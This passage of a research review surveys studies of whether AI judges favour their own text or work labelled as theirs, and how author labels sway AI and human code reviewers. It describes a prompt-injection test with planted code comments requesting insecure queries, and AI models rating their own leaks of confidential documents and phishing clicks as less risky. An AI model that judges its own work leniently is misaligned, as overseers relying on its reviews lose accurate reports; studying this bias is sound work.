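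The baseline also corrects for less than the researchers suggest. They intended it to remove general style preferences, such as a preference for long replies. But their definition lets either reply in a pair be the designated one, so the baseline should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. It would be the same for a judge that prefers long replies as for an equally consistent judge that prefers short ones. If the first judge also writes long replies, its preference for length will be counted as self-preference. All the judges may have favoured LongCat's replies, and favoured Claude's less than their marks implied.

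### A shared taste for AI text

To separate a judge's preference for its own text from a preference that all judges share, researchers need every judge to assess every model's text. Laurito and colleagues used this design in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), published in PNAS in 2025. Five models described 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and each model then chose between an AI's description and a human's. For products, every model chose the AI's description more often than human judges did. For example, the five models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36% of the time.

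Żatuchin reanalysed the results with this equation:

share = μ + writer + judge + γ·own

The share is how often a judge chose one model's descriptions over the human ones, and μ is the overall level. The writer term allows for some models' descriptions being popular with every judge, and the judge term for some judges choosing AI text more often in general. "Own" is 1 when the judge wrote the description and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for its own text. In this balanced design, it equals the judges' average for their own text minus their average for other models' text:

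| Material | Own text | Other models' text | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 points |
| Research papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |
| All three together | | | +1.9 |

The 95% interval for the combined figure runs from −0.8 to +4.6 points. To test whether chance could explain the combined figure, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of deciding which judge counted as the writer of which text, and 14% of them gave a γ at least as large. The study would almost certainly have detected an average preference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. The five models' shared preference for AI text over human text was many times larger than any preference for their own text.

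*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) leads to a similar conclusion, although its title suggests otherwise. The study used 2,245 real CVs written before generative AI was widespread. Several models wrote a new opening summary for each CV from the rest of its contents. When a model compared its own summary with the human one, it usually chose its own. After controlling for features such as length, tone and grammar, the researchers estimated the bias of the five large models at 67% to 82%. These figures are the chance of a model choosing its own summary minus the chance of it choosing the human one, so 82% means that it would choose its own about 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

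To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers had a model shortlist four of ten CVs. Five had human-written summaries, and five had the model's own summaries of the same people. Across 24 occupations, CVs with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

This comparison can't show whether a model favours its own summaries or AI summaries in general. Comparisons between two AI summaries are a better test, and they showed much weaker self-preference. With the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 15.5% over Llama 3.3's and 12% over GPT-4o's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference either way. When the researchers used human choices to measure quality, none of the three models had a statistically significant preference for its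 own summaries. However, the human sample was small, and the interval for one comparison ran from −22% to +47%.

An applicant who writes without AI is at a disadvantage whether judges prefer AI text in general or their own text in particular. With a general preference, applicants could get most of the benefit from any good model, but if judges strongly prefer their own text, applicants would have to guess which model the employer uses. Naming an AI as the author can reverse the preference for AI text, as it did in Haverals and Martin's second study.

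### Model families

Judges might also favour text by their relatives, such as an older model from the same company, which may have learned from similar data. *Play Favorites* tests for this with nine models, 596 prompts and marks from three human raters for each reply. Its regression is, in simplified form:

judge's mark = judge's starting level + β·human mark + γ·own + λ·family

β measures how closely the judge's marks follow the human ones. γ is the bonus for the judge's own replies, and λ is the bonus for replies by other models in its family. If a GPT judge gives relatives' replies higher marks than the human marks predict, λ is positive.

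The GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own replies, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average marks lay between 0.90 and 1.00. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so the effects could change which of the two ranked first. The method assumes that judges and people prefer the same styles. If a judge prefers a style that people don't, and its family tends to write that way, the regression will count this as family preference.

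There is little other evidence on model families. In Laurito and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's descriptions 2.2 points less often than Żatuchin's equation predicted, but they were the only two models from the same company. Żatuchin also reanalysed a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using two passages, one that a model had written and one from a search. The models relied 20 points more on their own passages and 16 points more on passages by models in the same family. But a model's own passage tends to contain the answer the model would have given anyway, and the same may be true of passages from its family. The models could therefore have relied on these passages more because they agreed with the answers, rather than because they favoured the source.

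### How much is left

The three studies with the most direct controls agree fairly well on the average, in percentage points:

| Study | What the control allows for | Average left | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | Difficulty of the question | +2.9 (+4.8 without news summaries) | −22.8 to +23.3 across judges and tasks |
| Yang, Hu and colleagues | Quality of the replies and the judge's consistency | +1.7 | −22.9 to +30.7 across judges |
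| Żatuchin | Each writer's popularity and each judge's taste for AI text | +1.9 | −1.0 to +5.4 across materials |

The averages for the first two studies come from their published results for individual judges. The three figures measure slightly different things. Roytburg and colleagues include only comparisons that the judge's answer should have lost, so their figure overstates the effect on all comparisons. If a judge's answers should lose 34 of 100 comparisons, raising their win rate on those 34 by 5 percentage points would add fewer than two undeserved wins.

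The best estimate is therefore that judges favour their own unlabelled work by roughly 2 to 5 percentage points on average, though the effect could be zero. Individual judges differ widely, as they did in Chae and colleagues' blind test. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, but Popov found the same split in autumn 2026, when two current judges favoured their own family's texts and a third disfavoured its own family's.

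For anyone choosing a judge, the spread matters more than the average, because a bonus of 2 points would rarely change a decision and one of 20 points often could. The most worrying judges are the large models that keep preferring their own wrong answer to another model's version of the same mistake. They rarely make such mistakes, but are poorly suited to catching them when they do.

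## Is a judge more lenient when the work is presented as its own?

A judge is usually more lenient when the work is presented as its own, but the size of the effect depends on how the prompt does this. A judge that reads "you wrote this" instead of "another model wrote this" tends to give a mark a few tenths of a point higher out of ten. Placing the work in the judge's own earlier turn can have a much larger effect. In one experiment, it made judges five times as likely to approve unsafe code.

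Both are examples of self-attribution bias, in which a judge is more lenient towards the same work when the prompt presents it as the judge's own. A judge can have this bias without favouring its own unlabelled text, because only the apparent author changes.

### Telling the judge that the work is its own

Chae and colleagues tested the effect of stated authorship on sets of 20 story ingredients, which have no writing style for a judge to recognise. Ten models, all from 2025 or 2026, picked the sets from a shared list, and the same models then acted as judges. They rated each set from 1 to 7 on its originality, its coherence, how much the ingredients depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling.

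In the blind part, every judge marked all 300 selections three times. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher marks on average, and Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also gave Kimi's selections high marks, so much of that gap probably reflected their quality. Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models gave their own selections lower marks, by 0.67 and 0.90 points. The researchers controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out the two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. The remaining preference for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

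For the labelled part, they took 40 pairs of selections per judge, each pair matched on that judge's blind marks. The prompt introduced a selection either as "your own selection" or as the choice of "another language model". Judges saw one selection at a time, and every selection appeared under both labels. The 4,800 replies gave these average marks:

| Who really made the selection | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
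|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by about 0.43 points, and which model had actually made the selection had almost no effect. Judges were as generous to another model's selection falsely labeled "your own" as to their own selection with the same label. The label raised scores more for originality (0.53 points) and for how much the ingredients depended on one another (0.57) than for coherence (0.29) or whether the story was worth telling (0.32).

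Comparing the labelled marks with the blind ones shows which label moved them. This table gives the change from the blind mark for each judge, with the gaps calculated before rounding:

| Judge | "Your own" | "Another language model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
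| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges gave higher marks to work labelled "your own" than to work labelled "another language model". Six of them both raised marks under the first label and lowered them under the second. For DeepSeek and Claude, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease. Llama gave lower marks under either label. Averaged over the ten judges, "your own" raised marks by 0.15 points and "another language model" lowered them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap was a penalty for work labelled as another model's.

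That split is less certain than the gap, because the study had no placebo label. With the label "another language model", judges are also told explicitly that an AI made the selection, and many judges give work lower scores for that alone.

### Research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment on longer texts. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in a similar style. The judges then marked them from 1 to 10 on an existing review form. The "your own" label had a smaller effect this time, and it did not always favour the judge's supposed work:

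| Score | "Your own" minus "another language model" | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.20 | below 0.001 |
| Novelty | +0.24 | 0.003 |
| Excitement | +0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.05 | 0.20 |
| Feasibility | −0.12 | 0.016 |

Judges rated the same proposals as more novel and exciting under the "your own" label, but as harder to carry out. A judge that rates an idea as more novel may also rate it as less feasible for that reason, though the experiment didn't test this. The feasibility result is fairly weak, because with five scores tested, at least one p-value that low would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the tests were independent. The overall score is more reliable evidence, and it suggests that the label's effect is not limited to lists of story ingredients.

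### More models, smaller effects

A much larger test found an even weaker effect. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had 40 model versions rate the reliability of proposed answers from 1 to 7. The same answer scored 0.105 points higher when the prompt attributed it to the judge than when it attributed it to another model (interval 0.058 to 0.157). Compared with an unsigned answer, the "own" label raised the score by about 0.06 points and the "other" label lowered it by about 0.05, although the second difference could be due to chance. Here too, the two labels seem to shift scores in opposite directions, but by about a quarter as much as Chae and colleagues found.

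The higher ratings did not make the models worse at correcting mistakes. In one test, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so no difference could appear. On a harder set of 60 public reasoning questions, 18 versions reached the right answer almost equally often under the two labels when the prompt proposed a wrong one (a difference of 0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −1.3 to 1.5). Their ratings of the proposed answers still differed by about 0.1 points. A label can therefore change a judge's ratings without changing how often it corrects errors, but the ratings still matter if a program uses them to rank answers or reject those below a cut-off.

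Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview includes a similar test of self-preference. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of that report, the test checks whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. The bias was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, larger for the older Haiku 4.5, and in between for Sonnet 4.6.

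### Placing the work in the judge's own turn

Khullar and colleagues tested whether ratings change when only the conversation implies who wrote the work. They compared ratings in a fresh context with ratings in two other formats. In the previous-turn format, the work appears in an earlier assistant turn, and in the same-turn format, the model writes and rates the work in a single reply.

The researchers used ten models released in 2024 and 2025 by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the first coding test, the models wrote patches for real bugs in open-source projects and rated how correct the patches were. The researchers chose bugs that a Llama model had failed to fix, so that many of the patches would be wrong. They then ran each project's tests to see which patches worked.

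In the second coding test, which was about safety, the researchers planted comments in the code that seemed to come from its maintainers and asked for something insecure, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that a model reads. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked it to rate each patch's risk and decide whether to approve it. In one setting, presenting the patch as the model's own made approval five times as likely.

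Two more tests concerned actions instead of code. One used 200 prewritten situations at a computer, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In the other, a model worked as an office assistant under threat of replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as the model's own action. Reversals of this kind were uncommon, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier workshop paper on the same bias, reports that models forced to click a phishing link then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

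### Telling good patches from bad ones

A judge that adds one point to everything it wrote is lenient, but it still ranks the patches correctly, and a developer could fix the problem by raising the pass mark. Khullar and colleagues therefore also measured how well the judge separated patches that passed their tests from patches that failed. Their measure was AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which has a simple meaning:

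AUROC = P(the passing patch gets the higher mark) + ½ × P(both get the same mark)

The AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen patch that passed a higher mark than a randomly chosen one that failed. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose two patches that passed get a 7 and a 9, and two that failed get a 3 and a 5. The patch that passed has the higher mark in all four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 1. Adding a point to every mark leaves it at 1. But if the judge raises only the 5 to an 8, that failed patch now has a higher mark than the passing patch with a 7. The judge then ranks three of the four pairings correctly, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

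The AUROC fell from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means the chance of ranking a broken patch above a working one, counting ties as half, rose from 1% to 8% and 11%. Scores rose more for broken patches than for working ones. Raising the passing score can't fully correct this because it would also reject working patches.

The paper is inconsistent about which model gave these marks. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but according to the caption of the figure that plots the marks, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Sonnet 4 was an outside judge of them. The caption is more detailed, so GPT-5 probably gave the 0.89 and the 0.92. Either way, the fall from 0.99 is a fair comparison, because the same model rated its own patches in all three formats. The uncertainty matters more when the researchers compare this result with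 ratings of patches the judge didn't write.

### Why stored examples miss the effect

Developers often test a judge before using it by building a fixed collection of good and bad patches and putting each one in the assistant's turn. Researchers call this off-policy testing because the judge did not produce the work. On-policy testing uses the judge's own work. Khullar and colleagues found that the off-policy AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and the same-turn format. When the judge reviews its own patches, the AUROC is 0.92 or 0.89. A developer with only the off-policy result would conclude that the format does no harm and choose a pass mark on that basis before letting the judge review its own patches.

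If the caption is right, the off-policy figures come from Sonnet 4 and the on-policy ones from GPT-5, so part of the difference could be due to the change of judge. Stronger evidence comes from a wider comparison in which the models rated one another's patches. Moving a patch into the assistant's turn changed both correctness and risk ratings most when the judge had written the patch itself, and often changed them little or not at all when another model had written it.

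This helps to rule out two simpler explanations. If the previous-turn prompt just invited higher marks, it would have raised them for everyone's patches. If the judge was only repeating the mistake it made when it wrote the patch, it would have missed the mistake in a fresh context too. In the coding tests, the bias appeared mostly when the judge had written the work and the conversation also presented it as the judge's own. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the models recognise their own work, but their experiments don't show how.

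The pattern has exceptions. The 200 computer situations were all prewritten, yet placing the actions in the judge's own turn still lowered some of the risk ratings. On prewritten essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when an essay appeared as their own. Gemma 3 was 2.42 points harsher out of ten, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient. A test on prewritten examples could therefore get even the direction of the bias wrong.

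Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could think before it rated the risk of its code, and found that more thinking did not consistently reduce the bias. They suggest that where the bias did weaken, the longer thinking may have made the patch seem less like something the model had just produced.

### Do the two studies disagree about labels?

Khullar and colleagues conclude that telling a judge who wrote the work does not by itself cause the bias, whereas Chae and colleagues present it as a cause in its own right. Their measurements differ less than their conclusions do. Khullar and colleagues had judges rate the same insecure patches in a fresh context with three wordings, which attributed the patch to the judge, to another model or to nobody. A given judge's averages typically stayed within 0.5 points of one another on a scale from 0 to 10, which allows for an effect of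 up to 5% of the range. The 0.43-point effect that Chae and colleagues found is about 7% of the six-point range of their scale, which runs from 1 to 7.

Converted to a ten-point range, the results for stated authorship are:

| Study and task | "Own" against "other", points in ten |
|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, story ingredients | 0.7 |
| Chae and colleagues, research proposals (overall score) | 0.2 |
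| Satla and Nagaraj, reliability of answers | 0.2 |
| Khullar and colleagues, risk of insecure patches | Typically 0.5 or less |

Only the story ingredients fall outside the half-point band, and only slightly. The two groups differ mainly in what they compared the label's effect with. Chae and colleagues asked whether it was above zero, and it clearly was. Khullar and colleagues compared it with the effect of placing a patch in the judge's own turn, which was far larger.

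The task may account for some of the remaining difference. It is a matter of taste whether twenty ingredients would make an original story, so a judge has little besides the label to decide close cases. But an insecure database query is a definite fault that the judge can find in the code. A study testing this explanation would have to use the same labels and judges on both kinds of work.

### The word "your"

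In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested which part of a stated label matters, using moral judgments instead of reviews. Eight models first rated 78 dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then planted a different position in the prompt and described it as the model's own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. They counted how often the model came to prefer the planted position to its original answer.

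GPT-4o did so in 91% of cases when the prompt described the position as the model's own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. The attribution had much less effect on the five models that Wang and Koch class as newer. Their gaps between "own" and "another AI" ranged from 5 to 27 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 had the smallest.

The planted sentence began "Note that your previous answer was", so either "Note that" or "your" could have caused the effect. Wang and Koch tested each without the other, using four models and 20 of the dilemmas. Across the four models, removing "your" clearly weakened the effect, while removing "Note that" made no significant difference. Qwen-3.7-Max fits this pattern best, and "your" alone was enough to produce the effect. It switched in 32.5% of cases with the full phrase, 35.8% with "your" alone and 10.0% with neither. GPT-4o needed both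 parts, switching in 80.6% of cases with the full phrase but only 24.2% with "your" alone. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version reacted about equally to all the wordings.

### Ownership or just position?

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models were about half as likely to change their first answer when they could see it (17.2%) as when it was hidden (33.2%). They may have favored the answer because it was their own, or any visible answer might have had the same effect.

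Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, showed Qwen3.5-27B its own worked answer to a question, either as its previous turn or as a solution by "another participant", and then added a note that gave a different answer. Under either description, seeing the worked answer made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer because of a misleading note. It also made the model less likely to correct a mistake. A short note with the right answer fixed 80% of wrong first answers when the worked answer was left out and 23% when it was included. This suggests that some of what looks like defending one's own work comes from having a worked argument in the prompt. But the model had written the text in both cases, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of familiar wording.

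In another experiment, where a false statement appeared made a large difference to whether models caught it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a false statement such as "5 × 16 = 96" in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the same statement as a user message, a tool output or a stored memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, at least one of these placements significantly raised the share of replies that named the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the statement inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so repetition was not the main cause.

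Each combination had at most 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had already let the error pass. The final answers also hardly improved, since the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the false statement. This may be why Ni, who counted final answers, found so little difference between the model's own turn and a quotation. Whether the model mentions the error is important for a judge, because its job is to report errors.

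Some tests find no leniency. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models would accept small edits to drafts that broke a simple rule, such as a requirement to write entirely in capitals. A program had confirmed that each edit fixed the problem. Four mid-sized models rejected 15.3% of the fixes to their own drafts in the conversation where they had written them. Models shown the same drafts in a fresh context rejected 20.4%. The difference could be chance, and with 85 drafts the study could have missed an effect of up to about 13 points. The model in the fresh context was also always different from the one that wrote the draft, and some of these models were much stricter than others. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) likewise found that one review in a fresh session was not clearly better than one in the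 session that produced the work.

Guey and Bougault may have seen no bias because accepting a fix is easier than reviewing a patch. The proposed edit shows the author where the fault is, but a judge rating its own patch has to find the fault first. The judges in Khullar and colleagues' study became worse at finding faults when they rated their own patches.

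## What happens when the judge reviews code?

Older judge models became stricter when a comment suggested that a novice had written the code, but hardly reacted when it suggested an expert. Few studies have tested author labels on current model reviewers, and fewer still have credited the same patch to a human and then to an AI. There is more evidence on human reviewers. Engineers at Microsoft rated the same code slightly higher when its author had a senior job title, though an earlier experiment with students found no such effect. The effect of an AI label also varies between groups of reviewers.

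### What the reviewer sees besides the code

Automated reviewers usually read more than the changed lines. According to *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), a study of attacks on these tools, they also take in a pull request's title, description and commit messages (the short notes that explain each change). The page may show the author's account name and job title as well. Suppose the discount patch arrives with these details:

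| Detail | Example | Authorship cue? | Status cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account name | "dana-w" | Yes | Only if the reviewer knows Dana's record |
| Job title | "Principal Engineer" | Yes | Yes |
| Commit message | "Reject a discount code on second use" | No | No |
| Co-author line | "Co-authored-by: Claude" | Yes | Claude's reputation |
| Note in the description | "Vibe-coded" (an AI wrote most of it) | Yes | Perhaps low |
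| Comment in the code | "I'm new to coding" | Yes | Low |
| Comment in the code | "Correct code" | No | No |

The last comment makes a claim about the code instead of its author, which makes it a useful comparison.

AI help with a pull request may appear in a co-author line that the tool adds or in the author's own words. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) used both to identify pull requests made with AI and counted the rest as human. According to the paper, this gives only a minimum for the AI share, because some authors don't mention AI. A reviewer that marked down declared AI work would therefore penalise only the authors who disclosed it.

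### Experts, novices and "correct code"

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how code comments affect a judge. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests. Each problem came with two solutions written by people, one correct and one that gave wrong answers, for a total of 2,000 programs. The researchers removed the original comments and inserted a single line at the top. For the expert and novice versions, they picked the line at random from ten templates. A third version had the words "correct code". The judge read the problem and the program, reasoned step by step and decided whether the program was correct, without tests or a reference solution.

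These are GPT-4o's results on Python:

| Inserted comment | Correct programs it judged correct | Incorrect programs it judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Expert | 84.6% (−0.1) | 60.8% (−2.3) |
| Novice | 79.6% (−5.1) | 71.0% (+7.9) |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% (+7.5) | 51.0% (−12.1) |

The expert comment changed little. The novice comment made GPT-4o stricter with both correct and incorrect programs. Its overall accuracy rose from 73.9% to 75.3% because it had been too lenient without a comment, accepting 37% of the incorrect programs. But it also became stricter with novices whose programs worked, rejecting 20% of correct programs with the novice comment, compared with 15% without it. The bare claim "correct code" misled GPT-4o more than either comment about the author.

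The effects varied between models. The table below shows the percentage-point change in how often each judge accepted a program, averaged across the published results for correct and incorrect programs in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript.

| Judge | Expert | Novice | "Correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.9 | −5.7 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.6 | −3.6 | +9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.1 | −9.2 | +16.8 |
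| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.8 | −1.0 | +25.6 |

All four judges were stricter with novices on average, though Llama only slightly. The expert comment made two of them a little more lenient and the other two a little stricter. Claude was already strict, so becoming stricter made it less accurate. On JavaScript, the novice comment cut the share of correct programs that Claude accepted from 67% to 48%, and its overall accuracy fell from 70% to 65%.

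The study had no placebo comment, such as a line giving the date, so part of each effect may come from adding any line. For comparison, replacing the variable names with random letters moved accuracy by an average of 4.3 points. Most of the expert comment's effects were smaller, so they may have nothing to do with expertise. The evidence for a novice penalty is stronger, because the novice comment shifted accuracy in the direction expected of a stricter judge in 95% of the cases that Moon and colleagues examined. All the effect sizes come from models that developers have since replaced.

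### A famous model's name

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same coding task. The 5,352 pairs covered writing programs, repairing them and writing unit tests (small checks on one part of a program). They added notes to the prompt, always in favour of answer A, the first one. Two were authorship cues. One attributed answer A to "the well-known model AlphaCode2" and answer B to an anonymised system. The other attributed A to the judge's own model family and B to a different system.

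If a note draws the judge towards A, accuracy should rise when A is right and fall when B is right. With the AlphaCode2 note, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, on program writing rose from 61.0% to 66.1% when A was right and fell from 44.3% to 38.7% when B was right. The famous name therefore shifted choices towards A by about 5 percentage points. The shift was about 6 points for repairs and close to zero for unit tests. The "own family" note had no consistent effect, with shifts from −3.7 to +1.5 points.

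Other notes had far more influence on this judge. Describing A's tone as "confident" and "constructive" shifted its choices on program writing by about 34 points. But Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was a poor judge even without a note. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, it made the same choice in only 50% to 66% of pairs, depending on the task.

The results for the other two judges are harder to use. Qwen3-4B gave a valid answer only 44% of the time, so its accuracy figures for different notes may reflect different sets of problems. The results for the third judge, a GPT model, have a more serious problem. All 33 of its published overall changes in accuracy, covering eleven notes on three tasks, match Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places. Two different models would not match this closely by chance, so the most likely explanation is an error in the results. The matching figures include a drop that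 the paper highlights, from 77.46% to 62.51% on unit tests. Until the researchers explain the match, these results are not separate evidence about GPT.

Neither study compared a human label with an AI label or tested a current reviewing tool. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested current models, the Claude 5.5 family, in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, but hid the author of every patch. They plan a later study that varies a note from the patch's author. When AI reviewers assessed conference papers, a statement that AI had written the whole paper lowered scores, while a statement that AI had helped with the code made no significant difference. Nobody has established whether the same holds for patches.

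### How human reviewers respond

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code. Each piece appeared under a fictional author with a neutral first name, who was either a Level 1 engineer (the most junior grade) or a Principal Engineer. The commit message ended with a statement that AI had or had not helped generate the code. The researchers assigned the job titles and AI statements at random.

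The engineers rated the same code 0.15 standard deviations higher under the senior title, and the author's competence 0.18 higher. A standard deviation measures the typical spread of the ratings. These effects are small. If we picked one code rating from each title at random, the senior author's would be higher roughly 54% of the time. The title had no significant effect on how many comments the engineers left or whether they would recommend hiring the author. In an earlier experiment by Yabesi and colleagues, with university students as reviewers, the author's seniority did not affect assessments of code quality. Butler and colleagues suggest that professionals are more used than students to treating a job title as a sign of expertise.

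The AI statement made no detectable difference. The estimated change in the competence rating was −0.03 (95% interval −0.13 to +0.06), which rules out a large penalty in this group but not a small one. Of these engineers, 98% used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues compare them with reviewers in an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where only reviewers who had not adopted AI penalized AI-assisted engineers. The Microsoft statement also described AI as an assistant to a named human, not as the author. Some engineers may have overlooked the statement, and the researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed it.

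Senior authors also have an easier time in real code reviews. Murphy-Hill and colleagues had earlier analysed more than two million reviews at Google and found that senior engineers had 62% lower odds of strong pushback from reviewers than junior ones, after controlling for tenure and features of the change. Senior engineers may simply write better code, or reviewers may treat the same code differently because of its author. To estimate the share due to reviewers, Butler and colleagues converted the odds ratio, 0.38, to standard deviations:

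d = ln(0.38) × √3/π ≈ −0.53

They then divided their own effect on perceived competence (0.178) by this figure (0.534) and got about 33%, so bias on identical code could account for about a third of the gap at Google. The estimate is very rough, as Butler and colleagues acknowledge, because an opinion of the author is different from pushback on a change. The number of comments is arguably closer to pushback, and the author's title did not affect it, so the true share could be much lower.

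Other groups react more strongly to an AI label. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), by Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, participants chose between two patches for a security flaw. AI models had written both, but the researchers then told participants that a human had written one of them and let them change their choice. Participants switched 17% of the time when told they had chosen the AI's patch, and 6% when told they had chosen the human's. The whole difference came from master's students, who switched in 30 of 158 cases after the AI label and 10 of 158 after the human one. The 14 professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases after each label, but this sample is too small to show that professionals are unaffected.

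A label can also change how people review code without changing their verdict. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code. Participants looked longer at passages labelled as AI-generated, spending about 15 seconds (60%) more on one complex 25-line passage. The length of their eye movements stayed about the same, which suggests that they read at the same level of detail. However, the label also highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing it with the code. The researchers did not measure whether participants found more faults.

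People report stronger reactions to AI authorship than some experiments find. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written pull requests. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI's pull request and 19% would block a human's. But the paper also cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a small code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect. The survey asked about whole pull requests, where it may matter more who will explain and maintain the code.

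### What running tests can settle

A reviewer that can run the discount patch can test it by entering the same discount code twice. If the shop accepts the code the second time, the patch is wrong, whoever wrote it. A refusal doesn't prove the patch is right, because it may still fail in an untested case, such as when two customers enter the code at the same moment.

Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company with its own automated review tool, found that model reviewers can miss many wrong patches even when they can run tests. They gave Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 the same 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. Every patch had passed the tests of a standard benchmark, but stronger tests and a recheck of the results showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the whole project, run commands and write their own tests. They still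 accepted 45% to 51% of the wrong patches at high effort, a setting that makes the model work longer, and 65% to 78% at low effort. They rarely rejected correct patches, doing so in 27 of 315 reviews.

These reviewers were therefore lenient even without knowing who had written the patches. An expert's name could raise approvals further, while a novice's name might lead the reviewer to catch more faults, as it did with GPT-4o. The experiment can't show whether either would happen.

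Tests can also be too strict. The researchers reclassified seven patches as correct because they had failed only for lacking a detail of the official fix, such as a function name, that the bug report never mentioned. Even after these corrections, 32 of the 55 wrong patches lacked behaviour that the bug report may not have required. Someone has to decide what a patch should do before a test can show whether it does. For the web shop, that might mean deciding whether a customer who returns an order should get the discount code back.

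Even when the requirements are clear, the judge still has to decide things like whether the next developer will understand the patch. In the study by Iannone and colleagues, 36% of the explanations for choosing a patch mentioned how easy it was to understand, and 20% mentioned how easy it would be to maintain. The author's status can affect these judgments. The Microsoft engineers rated the same code less readable when a junior engineer's title appeared beside it.

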